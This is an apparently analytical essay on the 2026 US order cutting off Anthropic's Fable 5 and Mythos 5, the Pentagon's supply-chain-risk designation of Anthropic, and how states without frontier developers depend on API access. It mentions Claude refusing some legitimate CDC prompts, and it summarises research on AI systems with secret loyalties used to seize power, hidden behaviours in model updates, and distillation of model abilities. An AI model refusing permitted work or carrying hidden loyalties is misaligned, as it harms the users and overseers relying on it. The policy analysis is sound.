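The essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make giving access to a model a release either. This is a good argument about the wording of the rule, but it is weaker in practice because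 Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek used distillation to extract abilities from its models.

The regulations also exempt software that a company has distributed widely. According to the essay, Anthropic might have been able to use this exemption, though it seems to fit a model that anyone can download more naturally. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. A developer that keeps its weights private may therefore face a restriction it could have avoided by publishing them.

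### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order didn't mention American users. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic checked identity documents for only a few kinds of use, and it said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A French student in Texas and her American roommate connect from the same place, and an American on holiday in Rome connects from an Italian address. People who use a model through a business's product are even harder to identify. If a bank builds a chatbot on Fable, Anthropic sees the bank's API key but doesn't know who is typing.

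Even a check that caught 99% of foreign nationals would have left Anthropic at risk of criminal penalties. If 50 million foreign nationals used a model, the check would miss 500,000 of them, and each could be a violation of the order. Switching the model off for everyone was the only safe way to obey. Reddie remarks that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it made American customers feel the effects of an order about foreigners.

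Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A provider with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. But it would have to collect proof of nationality from everyone, including people who only want help with a letter. That would give the provider more power to observe its customers and exclude people who lack the right papers.

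### What officials said they feared

The government gave several reasons for the order, and they call for different remedies. According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote in his letter that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models, which closely follows the wording of the regulation he relied on. He didn't explain what those users would do with the models, and Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details.

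David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a more specific account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the weakness in Fable's safeguards was serious, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He presented the order as a reluctant last resort. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

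The official who spoke to Axios said instead that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the government also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A better filter on Fable would have addressed Sacks's complaint, but not the concerns about Mythos's partners or the government's own security.

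Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor. It later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company and asking the government to lift the restrictions. If Anthropic was right, the order protected almost nobody, since an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to a model still on sale. The order also meant that organisations using Mythos to defend their networks lost access to it.

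Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. When members pressed him on whether BIS had analysed the models itself, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards Fable had before the order and the ones it had afterwards, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards might still be too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation.

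### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, listed in an annex to his letter, to use Mythos 5 again without a licence. They included large companies and government agencies. Foreign nationals who worked for these institutions could use the model too, as could Anthropic's foreign staff. In effect, access now depended on a user's employer instead of their nationality, and a provider can check employment far more easily.

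Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He also reserved the "right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" (Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026)). He did not mention Fable.

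The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter to address the reported weakness. The filter also blocked more of the harmless requests from people writing and debugging ordinary code.

Anthropic also made wider commitments. It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this resembles the review that the executive order had left voluntary. Anthropic says some of it continued work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so the shutdown was not the only reason for the commitments.

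### Customers who need the government's approval

On the day the government let some Mythos users regain access, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, Semafor reported. The government had asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). So officials were helping to decide who could use two rival companies' models before the 60 days for designing the voluntary scheme were over.

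This changes the objection that providers choose their customers on their own. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing itself in April, but in late June an organisation that wanted Mythos needed approval from both Anthropic and the government. The government stayed involved in some form after the legal requirement ended. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials to restore access for Glasswing's other American and foreign partners.

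The approval also became less voluntary than the executive order implied. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's pathway. Developers can still refuse the review, but after the Anthropic shutdown they know their own models might be restricted.

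### A lawsuit that ended too early

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June. It said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, that the model was essential to its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion had asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement.

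Commerce's export decisions are hard to overturn in court. People who challenge an agency's decision usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges review whether the decision was reasonable, but the export statute exempts most of Commerce's decisions from that review. A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or clearly goes beyond what Congress allowed, though judges interpret the second argument narrowly. In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington decided that Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on Commerce's export blacklist, was unlikely to succeed with that second argument.

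Legion may have had a better case, because whether API access is an export is a question about the limits of the statute. It also made an argument based on protections for "informational materials", which in American sanctions law reflect the right to free speech. But Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on either argument.

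The government can end such a case by withdrawing the measure. In an earlier dispute, the State Department dropped its policy of denying a company's applications to export arms while the company's appeal was pending. The D.C. Circuit (2007) then dismissed the appeal as moot, because there was nothing left to decide, and threw out the lower court's judgment. American courts sometimes hear a finished dispute if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a trial. An order that lasts less than three weeks might qualify, but a customer that has its model back has little reason to pay lawyers to pursue the case.

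### Proof of control or proof of danger

Defenders of API control can point to the speed of the shutdown. Commerce identified one company, imposed a duty on it and had the models withdrawn worldwide in a single evening. The department could not have done the same to Kimi K2.7, which comes from a company in Beijing. The department's spokesman, Benno Kass, also noted that the government had resolved its concerns in just two weeks.

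The shutdown was fast partly because Anthropic chose to obey an order that it considered unjustified and whose legal basis was uncertain. Refusing would have risked criminal penalties, and the company had just filed confidentially to go public. Most large companies would probably have made the same choice. An unlawful order at a control point like this one can be about as effective as a lawful one, at least for the first few weeks.

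Critics see the same events as a warning about government power exercised without published criteria. The four House members asked what evidence Commerce had required, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, said the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

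Without criteria, it is hard to rule out favouritism. Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* adds that the administration had dropped a Biden-era scheme for collecting the results of developers' safety tests, which might have alerted officials to a weakness before the launch. The article also notes alarm among allied governments, which had lost access too.

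These readings are compatible. The shutdown is strong evidence that a home state can control a model behind an API, and the critics mostly accept this but object to how the government decided. Even Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models. Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for such a power, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein likewise concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

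Published standards might have changed the outcome. After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging weaknesses in safeguards. One proposed measure is how much a weakness adds to what people can do with existing tools. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the June case would have scored low on that measure. A scale that AI companies write for themselves may be too lenient, but the government could adopt a stricter one and still tell companies about it in advance.

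### Chips, weights and access by December

In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access, but it covered chips. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computers in a third country.

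The rule departs from BIS's earlier view that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority to issue all of the rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and the bill still hadn't become law. If a court upheld the rule, Commerce might find it easier to argue that it can control access to models. But the rule depends on the export of a physical chip, and a customer who uses Fable doesn't receive one.

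The same rule removed the only entry on the American control list specifically for AI model weights. The Biden administration had added the entry, which covered the weights of some models, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the change, but the entry formally stayed on the list until the November rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explain.

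Congress also focused on hardware. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. None of these measures sets out when the government may withdraw a model that a company hosts, so Commerce can still send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

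## When a provider and its own government disagree

In June 2026, the Commerce Department decided who could use two of Anthropic's models, and the company obeyed. Earlier that year, Anthropic had tried to limit what the Defense Department could do with its models. The Defense Department responded by designating the company a risk to national security, and two courts have disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully. When a provider refuses to serve a coding tool or a bank, the complaint is that a private company has too much power over its private customers. A provider that refuses its own government may be checking public power, or it may be taking some of that power without having been elected.

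### Two restrictions in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had its own version, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The terms of use for the Pentagon allowed some uses that ordinary customers' terms did not, including offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

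In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans.

The two sides may not have been far apart on substance. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Banning those uses would hardly restrict a buyer that didn't plan them. But people disagree about what counts as mass surveillance or human involvement, and the Pentagon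 didn't want a supplier's interpretation to matter.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the government needed a product that the first treated as too dangerous to buy.

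Amodei refused. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 4 March, Anthropic received notices designating it a supply chain risk under two laws. According to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (Lin, 2026), the government had never before given an American company this label, which is mainly for foreign spies, terrorists and other hostile groups.

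### What Anthropic could control

The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. An API provider can do this to its customers, but once Anthropic has given Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. A monitoring program scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before using.

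This is closer to handing over a copy than to structured access. Anthropic could still train a model to decline some tasks, write limits into the contract or withhold the next version. But it had no technical way to enforce the contract. If an officer had used Claude Gov to monitor millions of Americans, the company would probably have found out only if someone told it.

Anthropic has more power over an agency that uses its ordinary commercial service. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic's safeguards interfered with the agency's work when Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected bad faith.

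The Pentagon later changed its argument. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he no longer made that claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might supply a secretly altered update. This risk is harder to rule out, because testers can't find every hidden behaviour in a model. But it exists with any supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' models, saying instead that it could not trust Anthropic itself.

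### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts:

| | First designation (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second designation (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspends the designation | 8 April: refuses to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
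| Central reason | The government retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude's restrictions would stop it doing authorised work |

In her March ruling, Lin declined to decide who should set the limits on military AI. Everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find a supplier that allowed all lawful uses. She asked only whether the government had broken the law by going further. Her injunction also covered the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media.

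In August, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael had written three days after the public announcements. In it, he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

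The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government. In April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Every frontier model is a black box, so this doesn't explain why the Pentagon should exclude Anthropic's.

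The majority relied more on what Anthropic had built. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reason to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

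That reading could apply widely, because all the leading providers train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic told the court that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had objected in her dissent that the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of sabotage, because a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it.

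Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't stop other agencies from using Claude.

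Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The prohibitions he described are much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. That objection rests on a general argument about democracy:

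1. Elected leaders, within the law, should decide how a country fights and gathers intelligence.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. Voters can't remove the supplier's managers.
4. The government should therefore buy AI only from suppliers that allow every lawful use.

Even if each step is right, the argument only supports changing suppliers, not banning defence contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Government lawyers told Lin in March that contractors would not lose their contracts over such business.

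The second step depends on whether the government can switch to another provider. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the break. But switching takes time. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower case for the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern is serious once an army has built its systems around one model, but weaker when the supplier states its limits in advance, as Anthropic did. The Pentagon had also worked under similar limits for about two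 years without calling them a security risk.

The argument for letting a supplier refuse starts from the possibility that officials will abuse their power:

1. Officials sometimes break the law, and new technology can let them do harmful things that no law yet forbids.
2. Courts and legislatures may not find out or act in time.
3. A company is generally free to decline a sale, or to sell for some purposes only.
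4. By refusing, it can therefore restrain the government without taking over any public decision.

American telephone companies helped the government monitor calls without warrants, which supports the first two steps. The phrase "all lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. The government's lawyers usually decide first, and a secret programme may run for years before a judge reviews it.

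Some dangerous uses may be lawful. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a hypothetical system that combines purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications, all lawfully collected, to look for possible crimes. It might find thousands that nobody had noticed. A government could then prosecute its opponents and ignore its allies, and the people it charged would struggle to prove that it had singled them out.

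The conclusion is less secure, because a company free to refuse mass surveillance is also free to refuse an agency investigating it. Much depends on how the company refuses. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. Insisting on approving individual operations would come close to the veto Hegseth described. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. On her account, it offered a product with known limits and was willing to lose the customer, which seems more like a check on the government's power than a usurpation of it.

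Shevlane suggested that providers could refuse a repressive government, which is easiest when that government is foreign. A provider's home government can retaliate. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. A provider that depended more on government contracts might have given in.

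### Records that can protect or expose people

An API provider's records could help reveal government abuse. If an agency used a hosted model to compile files on opposition politicians, the provider's logs could contain the requests and the account that sent them. A court might obtain those logs even if the agency had deleted its own. Anthropic has no such records for Claude Gov, so an investigator would have to rely on the Pentagon or its contractors.

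But the government can use the same kind of records to watch the public. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known American search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators were looking for the administrator of a child abuse website, who had told an undercover agent about some harmless prompts he had typed. They asked OpenAI who had sent those prompts. Few people would object to that investigation, but officials could use the same method to find someone who had asked a chatbot how to organise a protest. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

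American law makes some customer data harder for investigators to get than others. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, investigators can generally get a customer's name and payment details with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval. For most other account records, they need a court order supported by specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation. For the content of messages, they generally need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. OpenAI's published policy also requires a warrant for content. Congress wrote the Act with email and stored files in mind, and courts have rarely had to decide how it applies to chatbots.

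The engineer in Chile has less protection. In 2008, Congress allowed intelligence agencies to obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. Such demands are secret, so she would not know if a provider had received one about her.

A provider that deletes records after 30 days has less to hand over than one that keeps them for two years, but also less evidence if an agency misuses the model. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by requiring long retention for government accounts and short retention for private ones.

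### When nobody refuses

A provider is no check on the executive if it supports the executive's actions. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, which might already lead a government or an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers who obey and officials who keep quiet. The authors argue that leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or a few people could get exclusive access to abilities nobody else can match.

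LawAI makes a similar point about ordinary government. Civil servants and soldiers can refuse an illegal order or report it, and they risk prosecution if they carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unlawful surveillance programme needs 1,000 analysts, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know about the programme, that chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. Real colleagues influence and intimidate one another, so their choices aren't independent, but fewer participants still means fewer people who might object.

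An executive and a provider working together would have more of what such a scheme needs than either has alone. The government has legal authority, data and armed forces, and the provider has the models and the people who know how to change them. A provider that controls access through an API can more easily give one customer abilities it withholds from everyone else. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend that governments buy military AI from several providers and that outsiders test models for secret loyalties. Their argument concerns systems that could replace soldiers and officials, and it relies on scenarios rather than actual attempts.

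Less dramatic forms of cooperation already make oversight harder. In September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the frontier developer xAI. A federal judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Three watchdog groups say the panel violates a law on open advisory committees, but the court hasn't ruled on that claim. The organisation running the project says participating companies gain no advantage in winning contracts.

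Congress may also find it harder to question providers directly. Defense Daily reports in *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* that President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to handle those requests jointly with it. Independent evaluators might discover a problem, but Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything.

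### A vote before deployment

LawAI proposes that the government's most dangerous uses of AI require Congress's approval in advance, much as senior officials require Senate confirmation. Congress would first pass a law listing "Protected Use Cases", in which agencies would need its permission to use certain kinds of AI. These could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the United States.

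To use AI for one of these purposes, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system, its safeguards, who could operate it and which later changes would be allowed. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill permitting only that deployment. The bill could make the permission expire after a few years or require regular reports. Agencies could build and test systems without a vote, and Congress could exempt low-risk ones. Officials who wilfully broke the ban and companies that wilfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

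These penalties would let a company that refused to help with unapproved surveillance cite an act of Congress instead of its own terms of service. If Congress had approved the programme, the company might still refuse, but it would find it harder to argue that the executive was acting alone.

The proposal would cover only part of the Pentagon dispute. Mass surveillance of Americans would fall within the suggested categories, but autonomous weapons used abroad would not, unless Congress added them. The president could also veto the original law, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

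Congress is often deadlocked, and few of its members have the knowledge to judge a frontier model. LawAI accepts both criticisms and suggests a new research office with its own technical experts, some working for each party. Deadlock would at least leave the ban in place, though the ban would block useful systems as well as dangerous ones. A Congress controlled by the president's party might still approve an abusive system, but its members would have to vote for it publicly.

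## What access controls mean for states without a frontier developer

In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in every country with a single letter. The governments of France, India and Chile could not have ordered that access restored. A state can give orders to a provider based in its territory, but a state that depends on a foreign provider has to ask, bargain or prepare to do without.

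### Cutting others off and watching them

The political scientists Farrell and Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), before frontier AI existed. They observed that international networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from the network, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect information from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see into every cell.

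To control a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compared the internet with financial messaging, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. In finance, the United States and its allies could both monitor and exclude others, provided they agreed. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for requiring them to cut off another country.

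API access now looks more like finance, in that a government can cut off users abroad through companies in its own jurisdiction. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June order as a chokepoint closing. The Commerce Department issued the order under an existing export law and didn't need any ally's agreement, because the provider was American. But no court has ruled on whether the law allows such an order, so the government may have less authority than it claimed.

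The panopticon effect is harder to notice than a shutdown. If a French water company uses Mythos to search its software for flaws, Anthropic's records may contain a list of ways to attack the French water supply. American intelligence agencies might secretly obtain those records under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The water company could protect itself against a shutdown by also signing up with OpenAI, but a second American company would then hold its records.

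### Where the computers and models are

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects, in which governments outside the United States and China pay for national computing, models or data. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports an estimate, based on 2025 data, that those two countries have about 90% of frontier computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the index, write that all fifty of the top-ranked models came from the two countries, while the August 2026 update says "virtually all".

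Other governments are trying to catch up. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. But more than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have an American partner. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the computing projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, though these totals combine announced plans with money already spent.

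CNAS argues that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another part of the American supply chain. That is true, but the move can still be worthwhile. An order can stop a hosted model in an evening. If France could no longer buy new chips, the ones already running in French data centres would keep working, and the government would have months or years to respond.

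### How allies responded to the shutdown

In February, CNAS (2026) wrote that countries developing AI were hedging against the possibility that Washington would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage. The June order still came so quickly that foreign users had no time to prepare. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it.

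Some of the people who lost access were defending essential services. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that the Project Glasswing members who lost Mythos 5 included energy, water, health and telecommunications operators in countries such as France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic no matter which company ran the servers.

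CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that Washington had shown it could use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, and that allied governments had no real way to contest this.

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Évian, France, three days after the order. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that if Washington could cut off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer as well. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports his reasoning that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure.

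The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use the most advanced American models. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), European governments planned to stay out of the feud between Trump and Anthropic and lobby for a place on the list. The European Commission's spokesman said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", but the Commission had no quick way to enforce this. The summit ended without an agreement. Allied complaints may have helped get the controls lifted two weeks later, but the institutions on Commerce's first list for Mythos were all American.

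### What a dependent state can bargain with

Macron's warning relied on *market access*, the most obvious source of leverage. Providers want foreign customers, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that a growing amount of the American laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. The EU can use this leverage through the AI Act, which lets it fine a provider or keep a model off the market. Any country can pass such a law, but a provider may decide that a small country's market isn't worth the trouble.

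Data-protection law lets regulators restrict how a provider uses people's data. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. But data-protection law does not give anyone a right to use the provider's service.

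Governments can also use their power as large buyers of software. A health ministry can sign only contracts that promise notice before a model becomes unavailable and help with moving to another. It can also favour domestic suppliers. After the shutdown, the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe proposed a "Buy European Tech Act", according to 24 Chasa's *Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*. Such a law would give companies like France's Mistral more customers, though public bodies might have to use weaker models in the meantime.

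A government can require a provider to serve its citizens from data centres inside the country, but this *local hosting* protects the country less than it seems to. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with the right legal order can make an American company hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The June shutdown would also have applied to servers outside the United States, such as one near Paris.

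Hosting a model gives a state more control if the state holds the weights, as the Pentagon does with Claude Gov, which Anthropic can't switch off. An ally could ask for the same arrangement, but Washington would have a stronger legal basis for refusing, because sending weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a question is.

Each of these tools is more powerful when states use it together. A provider can more easily do without Chile's customers than those of the whole EU, which has about 450 million people.

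### Whether a threat to exclude a provider is credible

A threat to ban a provider works only if the provider would rather comply than leave and believes the state would carry out the ban. Suppose a government demands a change that would cost a provider $80 million. If the provider earns $50 million in that country, it will probably leave. It has good reason to comply if the demand comes from a bloc of countries where it earns $5 billion.

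But suppose losing the model would cost the bloc's economy $20 billion, while the problem the bloc wants fixed costs it only $1 billion. The provider can then expect the bloc to back down. So the more a state needs a model, the less believable its threat to exclude the provider. Italy's order worked in 2023 partly because OpenAI could meet the demands cheaply and Italians could manage without ChatGPT for a month. A month without the model would be much harder for a country whose hospitals and banks ran on it.

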